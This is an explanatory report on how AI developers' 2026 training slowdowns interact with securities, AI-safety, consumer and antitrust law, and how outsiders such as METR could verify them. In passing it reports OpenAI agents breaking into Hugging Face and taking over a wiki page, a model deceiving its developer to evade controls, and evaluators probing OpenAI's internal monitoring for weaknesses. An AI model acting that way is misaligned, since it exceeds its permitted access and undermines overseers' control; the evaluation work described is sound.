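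The duties to speak mostly concern "material" facts. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the total mix of available information. When an event is uncertain, courts consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. Suppose a company has quarterly revenue of $10 billion, 80% of it from recent models, and a six-week training delay has a one-in-four chance of cutting the revenue from those models by a tenth. The possible loss is $800 million, or 8% of revenue, and the expected loss is $200 million, or 2%. No fixed percentage determines whether that is material. The reason for a delay can matter more than its length, for example if the company stopped because someone had stolen its model weights.

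A company faces stricter rules when it first sells shares to the public. Its prospectus must describe the material risks, and buyers can sue over a material error or omission, even an innocent one. The company also can't describe a harm that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly because the company had relied on general warnings about security flaws after finding one in its Google+ social network. A developer that has already postponed a training run should therefore say so, as Anthropic did, and not just warn that safety work might slow it down.

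Once its shares are trading, a company must discuss known trends and uncertainties in its quarterly reports. Between reports, it must file a notice within four business days of certain events. These include a material cybersecurity incident but not a delayed training run, so a company might have to disclose a theft of model weights within days, but not the pause that followed.

Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, which has a broader rule. Except in unusual circumstances, a company must promptly publish material information that could affect its share price. A company may wait if publishing would harm its plans and it can keep the information secret. Courts have generally not let investors sue over breaches of this rule, so the exchange has to enforce it.

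Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", prevents a listed company from giving material information to selected investors first. If an executive deliberately tells an analyst or a large shareholder about a pause, the company must tell the public at the same time. If the executive reveals it by accident, the company must publish the information promptly, normally within about a day. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, or ordinary contacts with governments and evaluators, so Anthropic could tell the White House about a pause before it told the market.

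Where the company publishes also matters. In 2013, after Netflix's chief executive posted viewing figures on Facebook, the Securities and Exchange Commission advised that companies could use such channels if they had told investors where to look. Without that notice, an executive's personal page was unlikely to be enough. Amodei's essays appear on a personal website, so Anthropic would be wise to announce any material delay through an official channel too. It has some protection from lawsuits over an expected restart date if it presents the date as a forecast and explains what could change it.

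Under these rules, a developer can still slow down without announcing it, but a large slowdown is hard to keep quiet for long. A listed company might stay silent about a material delay for some weeks, but during that time executives and staff who know about it can't lawfully trade the shares, and the company can't safely sell new ones.

OpenAI is still privately owned. It files no quarterly reports, and neither Regulation FD nor Nasdaq's rule applies to it, so securities law did not require it to tell the public about its pauses in August and September. The anti-fraud rules do apply to private share sales. Investors in a funding round could sue if OpenAI told them that training was on schedule when it had stopped, provided the delay was material. But OpenAI could tell them the truth in confidence without telling the public.

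### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

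The duty to comply could make a promise to pause enforceable. If a developer's framework says it will stop training after a certain test result and the developer keeps training, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer can rewrite the framework first or leave the promise out. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The legal duty may therefore never have covered the pause promise that Anthropic withdrew two months later.

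Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers catastrophic harm, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control if either leads to death or injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that lawmakers had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so any duty to report would probably have depended on whether they had deceived OpenAI in this way.

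New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. But developers will have much less time to report incidents in New York, where the limit is 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

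The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so the code can require a signatory to stop. The signatory would explain the decision to the AI Office, however, and has to publish a summary of its safety framework only where that would help to assess or reduce the risks. Incident reports must cover possible corrective measures, so if a developer had paused training in response to an incident, the AI Office might learn of it while the public did not.

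| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
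| False or misleading statements | Banned if material, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Banned | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
| Must a developer announce a slowdown? | No | No | No |

California's ban on false statements matters most to a developer that chooses to speak. It covers materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A company that announced a pause to reduce a catastrophic risk but kept training would very likely break this rule. A company that said it would restart in January, and honestly expected to, would have a good defence if it needed until March.

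SB 53 also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report such a violation to the attorney general, which makes a fake pause riskier. The final New York law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

The fine is too small to deter a large developer. At annualised revenue of about $50 billion, OpenAI takes in $1 million roughly every ten and a half minutes. Lawmakers first proposed a maximum of $10 million, still less than two hours' revenue. Damage to a company's reputation would probably matter more, as would a lawsuit by investors who relied on the same false statement.

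A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that companies would avoid this liability by talking less about catastrophic risk. That is plausible for interviews and essays, which no law requires. But companies still have to publish their frameworks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, so they can't avoid the subject altogether. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also protects an executive who gives an honest warning that turns out to be wrong.

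### When a broken pledge becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law, can act against deceptive business practices even if no AI law applies. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

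This test is hard to apply to a safety pledge. A bank might choose Claude because Anthropic promises to hold back dangerous models, but most subscribers have probably never read a safety framework. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company repeated the pledge in its advertising or in sales talks with businesses.

It would also matter when the company changed its mind. In 2004, the FTC took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, for renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. A developer that announces the end of a pause promise before acting against it is in a much better position. Anthropic did this in February 2026, so a deception case over the withdrawal looks weak. A case might be stronger if it focused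 on the preceding year, when Anthropic still published the promise while staff discussed replacing it, although those discussions don't show that the company had decided to do so.

California's consumer law may reach further, because customers can sue under it. In 2002, the state's supreme court held that Nike's press releases and letters defending its factory conditions could count as commercial speech, though they weren't ordinary advertisements. The case settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. A chief executive's essay about safety could raise the same issue, though customers now must show they lost money because of the claim.

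Small print may not protect a developer from a deceptive-advertising claim. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge let subscribers pursue such a claim against Anthropic over the usage limits of its Claude Max plans. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that the judge found the company's disclosures too far removed from its main sales pages to justify dismissing the case at that stage. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises a promise to pause shouldn't rely on an appendix to disclose that the promise lapses if a rival catches up.

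The FTC is investigating AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* (The Indian Express) reports that the agency plans to demand information from the companies and seek testimony from top executives. The inquiry is mainly about harm to consumers, including harm from AI systems that escape control, but it could also affect safety pledges, because the FTC could compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote internally. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violations.

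Honest warnings also carry a legal risk. In November, four non-profits asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's computers, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A company's account of why it paused could help such plaintiffs. American courts generally don't accept a precaution taken after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, since that would discourage people from fixing hazards. This rule may prevent plaintiffs from using the pause as proof of negligence, but it may not cover everything the company says about the pause.

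### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing or a bare promise to produce less, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

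Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court replied, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that a trade body couldn't decide otherwise. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case arguably stops agencies from accepting less competition in exchange for safety.

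Agreements to slow research have led to lawsuits before. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. They settled without a trial. The carmakers' slower research left the public breathing dirtier air, whereas AI developers would argue that slowing down protects people. Under the rule of reason, the developers would have a stronger defense if they showed that their agreement also improved competition, for example by giving customers models they could trust.

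A court may soon have to consider such arguments. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a proposed class action that four paying subscribers filed on 18 September. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when, on 12 September, the heads of the other three publicly supported Amodei's first essay. They also cite the July statement on pacing signed by AI company employees. The subscribers say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

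The plaintiffs must show that the developers agreed to act together, which takes more evidence than a few posts publicly agreeing with a rival's opinion. They must also show that they were harmed. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a judge in another case dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Subscribers to Claude or ChatGPT may struggle to show which models they would otherwise have had by now.

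*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the judge has refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. The ruling doesn't settle whether there was an agreement.

### One company's statement as an invitation

A company can also break antitrust law by proposing an agreement that nobody accepts. The Sherman Act's ban on restrictive agreements doesn't apply without an agreement, but the FTC can treat the proposal as an "invitation to collude", which is an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act.

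Valassis, an American publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, was in a price war with its only competitor. On a call with analysts in 2004, Valassis's chief executive said the company would stop pursuing the competitor's customers and would quote them higher prices, but would resume the price war if the competitor kept pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC alleged that the statement was addressed to the competitor, because it went into more detail than investors needed. Valassis settled in 2006.

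U-Haul, which rents out moving trucks, settled a similar case in 2010. The FTC alleged that U-Haul's chairman had told managers to contact Budget, a rival, about raising prices. It also alleged that he had said on an earnings call, knowing Budget would monitor it, that U-Haul would keep its higher prices for a while to give Budget time to raise its own, which didn't have to match exactly.

Compare two announcements that a developer could make:

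- **Its own decision:** "We will start training our next model in January, six weeks later than planned, to finish protecting its weights."
- **An offer to rivals:** "We will delay our next training run by six weeks if OpenAI and Google do the same."

In the first, the company gives investors and customers a date and a reason, and it will wait whatever its rivals do. Huamani reports that even the plaintiffs in the class action don't object to companies slowing down individually. In the second, the company names its rivals, tells them what it wants and makes its own restraint depend on their answer. Adding "otherwise we will return to full speed" would bring the second even closer to what Valassis said.

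The second sentence may be legal. Both FTC cases were about prices, and both settled without a court ruling. The FTC would have to argue that a delay in training harms customers comparably, and the developer would reply that it was warning the public about a danger. But a company can't count on winning the first case that a court decides.

This creates a problem for matching pledges, because the most practical kind, a promise to match one named rival, is also about as close to an invitation as a public statement can get. Anthropic's June 2026 pledge had the same conditional form.

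Developers have more freedom when they address the government. Under a doctrine from Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, competitors can generally lobby together for a law even if it would reduce competition. A developer therefore takes much less legal risk by saying "Congress should make every frontier developer wait 60 days" than by telling competitors "we will wait 60 days if you will".

### Exemption or guidance?

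In September, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

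OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because comparing security flaws carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on when to train. In a 2014 statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development, models' capabilities or release dates.

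Officials were unenthusiastic about an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that asking for new regulation and an exemption at the same time "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet any developer with a concern. The department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

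Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested that developers ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

A letter of that kind would offer limited protection because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the courts. Subscribers could still sue, and plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. An existing law on joint research limits registered ventures' liability to actual damages, but Holland & Knight considers this protection partial. Only Congress could reliably protect developers from private lawsuits over an agreement to slow down.

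On 3 December, the Justice Department published a nine-page memo on AI. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the memo reminds companies of their duties under existing law and makes clear that the department won't act as a "general regulator" of AI.

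## How can outsiders tell that a slowdown is real?

A company that lies about a slowdown may be breaking the law, but someone has to discover the lie before the law can be enforced. Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could have detected a false claim about Anthropic's pretraining delay. They saw neither the original start date nor the training run that Anthropic put off, and Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied enough to begin. The blogger makes a similar complaint about the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capabilities research. Amodei didn't say whether anyone would check the wait, log the jobs that used the new model or publish that log, though he wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

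None of this suggests that the delay was fake, but anyone who believes it was real is relying almost entirely on Anthropic's word and on the legal risk the company would run by putting a false statement in a prospectus.

### When is a delay worth believing?

Economists distinguish between costly signals and cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that people believe because someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses education as its example. Employers can't see an applicant's ability. But if able people find studying easier, a degree can identify them even if it taught them nothing useful, because less able people would find that getting one takes too much effort.

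Cheap talk is a claim that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that listeners can still learn something from such claims if they and the speaker want similar things. Listeners learn less as the two sides' interests diverge, and nothing once their interests are far enough apart.

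Suppose an AI company gains 4 units of benefit from being believed. A sincere company loses only 2 units from a six-week pause, because it values the safety work it does in that time, while an insincere company loses 6. If outsiders can see the pause, a sincere company comes out 2 units ahead by pausing and an insincere one ends up 2 units worse off, so only the sincere company pauses. If outsiders can see only the announcement, an insincere company can announce a pause, keep training and still gain 4 units. Outsiders then have no reason to believe the announcement, even when it is true.

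The pause also has to be too long for an insincere company to profit from faking it. If each week of pausing costs such a company 1 and being believed is worth 4, it would still profit from a three-week pause, so only a pause of more than four weeks could show sincerity. If a stock market listing raised the value of being believed to 7, even six weeks would be too short.

Imperfect checks can deter a fake pause. Suppose that a company gains 4 units if its fake pause goes undetected, but loses 8 through lawsuits and resignations if outsiders expose it. On average, the company gains nothing by lying if outsiders expose one fake in three, and loses 2 if they expose half.

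### Would the company have delayed anyway?

In the example, an insincere company loses a lot by pausing, but in practice it might lose much less. According to press reports, Anthropic said in its prospectus that the reason for the delay was to protect the model weights from theft. A company that cared only about profit would also want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable product. If Anthropic had to finish that work before it could safely start, it lost nothing extra by delaying, and could still announce the delay as a safety measure.

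A pause also costs a company little if it has other uses for its chips. A company as short of computing power as OpenAI was in September 2026 may be able to earn money from some of the chips that a training pause frees.

Lifland forecasts that the pretraining delay would barely hold back dangerous capabilities, which is another reason to think the delay was a weak signal. The forecast doesn't cover revenue, though, so the commercial loss could be larger. In the same forecast, the 14-day wait has more effect if Anthropic keeps to it. That makes the wait the better signal, but it is even harder for outsiders to see than a delayed training run.

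The size of the sacrifice can also mislead outsiders. A rich company can afford a delay that would ruin a poor one, so they might mistake its wealth for sincerity. They would learn more by asking what the company would have done if it cared only about profit, which requires knowing something about its original plans.

### Dates, chips, staff and releases

A developer could file its training schedule with an auditor every quarter, before it decided on any delay. If it didn't trust an auditor with the schedule, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that doesn't reveal the text. When it later released the schedule, anyone could recompute the hash to check that the text hadn't changed.

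Filing the date with an auditor would have proved that Anthropic had written down a November start, but not that it expected to meet it. A company could file an unrealistically early date and take credit for caution when the training run started late. Regular filings would make this harder, because the auditor would see how often the company missed its dates for ordinary reasons.

Records of computing use are better evidence of what happened. Pretraining occupies so many chips for so long that an inspector who could see every job on every chip would have little trouble spotting it. The inspector might still miss a run on rented chips that the records left out. Total electricity use would be very weak evidence, because the company can use the same chips for other work. To check the 14-day wait, the inspector would need a log of every job that used the new model, and would have to read a sample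 of those jobs to judge which were safety research.

Staff moves are hard to fake because other employees can see them. When Anthropic says it has transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security, hundreds of their colleagues can tell whether that is true, and journalists could check some of the moves by talking to those colleagues. But the transfers could be real without a slowdown, since an employee can do much the same work under a new job title and a growing company needs more security staff anyway.

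Outsiders can use release dates to check whether a developer is holding back releases, but they can learn little else from them. METR, which measures what AI models can do, found that Anthropic had three recent models it had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that one finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. Customers who judged Anthropic's speed by its releases would have missed all three.

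Those months are also a rare outside record of a developer's training schedule. If METR kept publishing them, a long gap between them would support a company's claim to have paused. The evidence would be rough, because METR reported the months when training ended, while Anthropic's announcement was about when pretraining would begin.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

An evaluator inside the company could combine all these records. In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators and called this "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise about pacing. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

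On 15 October, Anthropic announced details of the access it had granted to METR, an outside evaluator. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

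Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when there is a good enough reason, after internal approval. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see their work.

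METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, without revealing what they contained. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report but needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

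These terms are sufficient to check a slowdown. Evaluators can find out when a model's training began without knowing its architecture, and staff who know the original schedule may share it with them. But Anthropic didn't offer such terms immediately. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

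### What OpenAI offered instead

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Their terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are much narrower:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restrictions on publishing what employees say |
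| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. But none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can publish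 information from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

These restrictions could make a pause harder to check. If an employee told Apollo that a supposedly paused run had continued, Apollo would have to find the run in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. Apollo might not be looking for such a run, since, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

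In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but the pilot is not what Altman promised. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they were negotiating at all. OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees nervous about talking to assessors.

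### How METR measured Anthropic's speed

METR's best-known work at Anthropic measured how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. METR's researchers did the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used for training, headcounts, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

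For the main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

From this and other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

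In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because people had answered without much thought and faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers to collect data, do some of the analysis and comment on the work. They probably understood the data best, but they worked for the company under review.

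Anthropic's heavy redactions make all this difficult for anyone else to judge. The project's terms let Anthropic redact anything in METR's report of about 100 pages. METR could say only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a conclusion depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster.

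### Has anyone verified a slowdown?

No evaluator appears to have publicly confirmed any of the 2026 slowdowns. METR finished its research at Anthropic on 29 October, before the training run was due to start, so its review can't show whether Anthropic postponed the run.

METR's method is also too imprecise to detect a six-week delay after the fact. Suppose Anthropic improved its models at 1.9 times the old rate for 46 weeks of a year and made no progress in the other six. Its average for the year would be about 1.7 times the old rate, well inside METR's margin of error. The real effect would be smaller, because Anthropic continued other research.

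The six METR employees with ongoing access are better placed to check, because they could look up the original start date and see whether a large pretraining job ran before January. In Amodei's plan, the embedded evaluators' job includes verifying commitments. McCandlish described the speed review as separate from these evaluators.

Evaluators have tested a safeguard that OpenAI relied on when it restarted work. In August, OpenAI made wider monitoring of its models a condition for resuming ordinary research jobs. An employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR, which published the work on 22 October, says they found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders can use a test like this to judge whether a pause achieved its purpose, which they can't do from the pause's dates alone.

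Measuring speed can also show that a company should be slowing down under its own rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, from her reading of the November review, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Crossing it doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to delay, because that also depends on its rivals. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

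### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them?

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It does accept access to models and free use of them from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. This access matters more than payment because METR can't do the assessments without it, and a developer could stop inviting an evaluator whose findings embarrassed the company. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

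METR has criticised Anthropic in public anyway. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is better evidence of independence than a promise, but one case can't show how either organisation would behave if a bad finding threatened a major product launch.

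Goodfire's position as an assessor of OpenAI is more awkward. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to thezvi, who thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays any of its four assessors. Anthropic says its evaluators must not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an assessment isn't independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the objection is sound. A government agency could address it by assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from an industry-wide fee. Amodei's proposed law would do part of this by having government agencies, or organisations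 they license, test the models.

Independent evaluators can still have too much to read. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Krell is probably right about a full audit, but checking when one very large training run began is a far smaller job.

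### What can an evaluator confirm without giving away secrets?

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's review was that rivals could learn how to go faster. This is a good reason to hide a training method, but a much weaker one for hiding whether the company kept its word. Anthropic had already told everyone that pretraining would move from November to January. An evaluator could confirm that without revealing anything useful about how to build a model, by publishing a few facts:

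- whether Anthropic had a written plan to start in November, and when it changed the plan;
- whether any pretraining run above an agreed size began before the new date;
- how many times anyone used a new model for capabilities research during its 14-day wait.

Anthropic's motive would be harder to establish. To find out whether it would have delayed anyway, the evaluators would have to read its leaders' messages to each other from before the decision, and many of those might be confidential. The evaluators could publish their conclusion without the messages, but readers would then have to trust their judgement instead of Anthropic's. Evaluators at OpenAI couldn't read such messages on Slack, because they have no access to it.

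## How can a developer announce a slowdown without paying more than it must?

Good wording can keep customers from expecting a late product, limit rumours, and avoid promises that the company will have to break in public. It can't recover the weeks of training that the developer gives up. Little research exists on how to word such an announcement. The closest is a series of experiments on people and organisations that reveal their own bad news before somebody else does.

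### What experiments on confession suggest

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about themselves before an opponent does. In an early test, Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) gave mock jurors different versions of a trial. Some heard nothing damaging about the defendant, some heard a damaging fact from the prosecution, and some heard the same fact from the defence first. Jurors who heard it from the defence first found the defendant more credible and were less inclined to convict than those who heard it from the prosecution.

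Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, tested what a confession should contain. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician, Brian Wallace, who opposed corruption but whose team had taken money from a prohibited donor. One group learned this from an oversight committee and another from Wallace himself. Three more groups read Wallace's confession along with his reason for going public, an explanation of how his team had found the donation, or both. Everyone rated his trustworthiness, credibility and expertise from 1 to 9.

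The researchers pooled the results with those of five similar experiments, some about a doctor guilty of malpractice. Adding either explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible, though not more expert, even if he had done nothing to repair the harm. One team ran all six experiments, so the analysis covers less than a meta-analysis of the whole field would, but it does include results the team might otherwise have left unpublished.

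The researchers don't expect an explanation to help if it reflects badly on the confessor, for example if he spoke up only because an employee was about to expose him. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder worked when readers weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. AI companies can't count on such readers, since critics call their announcements marketing within hours. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six paired real cases from Western and non-Western cultures and concluded that the strategy may not work equally well everywhere. There is also evidence that stealing thunder helps companies with a poor reputation more than companies with a good one.

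A precautionary slowdown differs from these cases because nobody has done anything wrong. The experiments mostly compare confessing with being exposed, but a company that delays a training run might never be found out, so they can't show that announcing the delay is better than staying silent. A company that sounds as if it is confessing may also make people think it has done something wrong. According to *Implications of Stealing Thunder for the Impact of Expressing Emotions* (2013), organisations that disclosed a crisis themselves kept a better reputation if they expressed sadness than if they used only rational language. But an executive who sounded sad about a precautionary delay would only worry people.

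Unlike investors, students rating a stranger also have no money at stake. The study of product recalls found that investors punished companies for acting early.

The experiments are a better guide when an incident prompted the slowdown, especially if the victims already know about it. In that case the company should disclose every related incident at once, or say that it is still looking for others. Three weeks after OpenAI described its August pause, Fortune (2026) reported that a different group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. Anyone who had taken the August post as a full account then had reason to wonder what else it had left out.

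### What stops and what continues

A developer can name the exact stage it is slowing or pausing, such as pretraining, and explain it in half a sentence, since most people don't know what pretraining is. "Pause" alone fits in a headline and sounds decisive, but it usually overstates what the company is doing.

Naming the delayed stage may not be enough to prevent confusion. Amodei named pretraining in his post on X on 30 November, but the headline of HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) said the new Claude's release had moved to January. A customer who believed this would have expected the model in January, when its first training stage was due to begin. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* led with the separate hold on releases. Amodei mentioned only in a footnote that smaller-scale work was continuing, as Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку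 новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reported.

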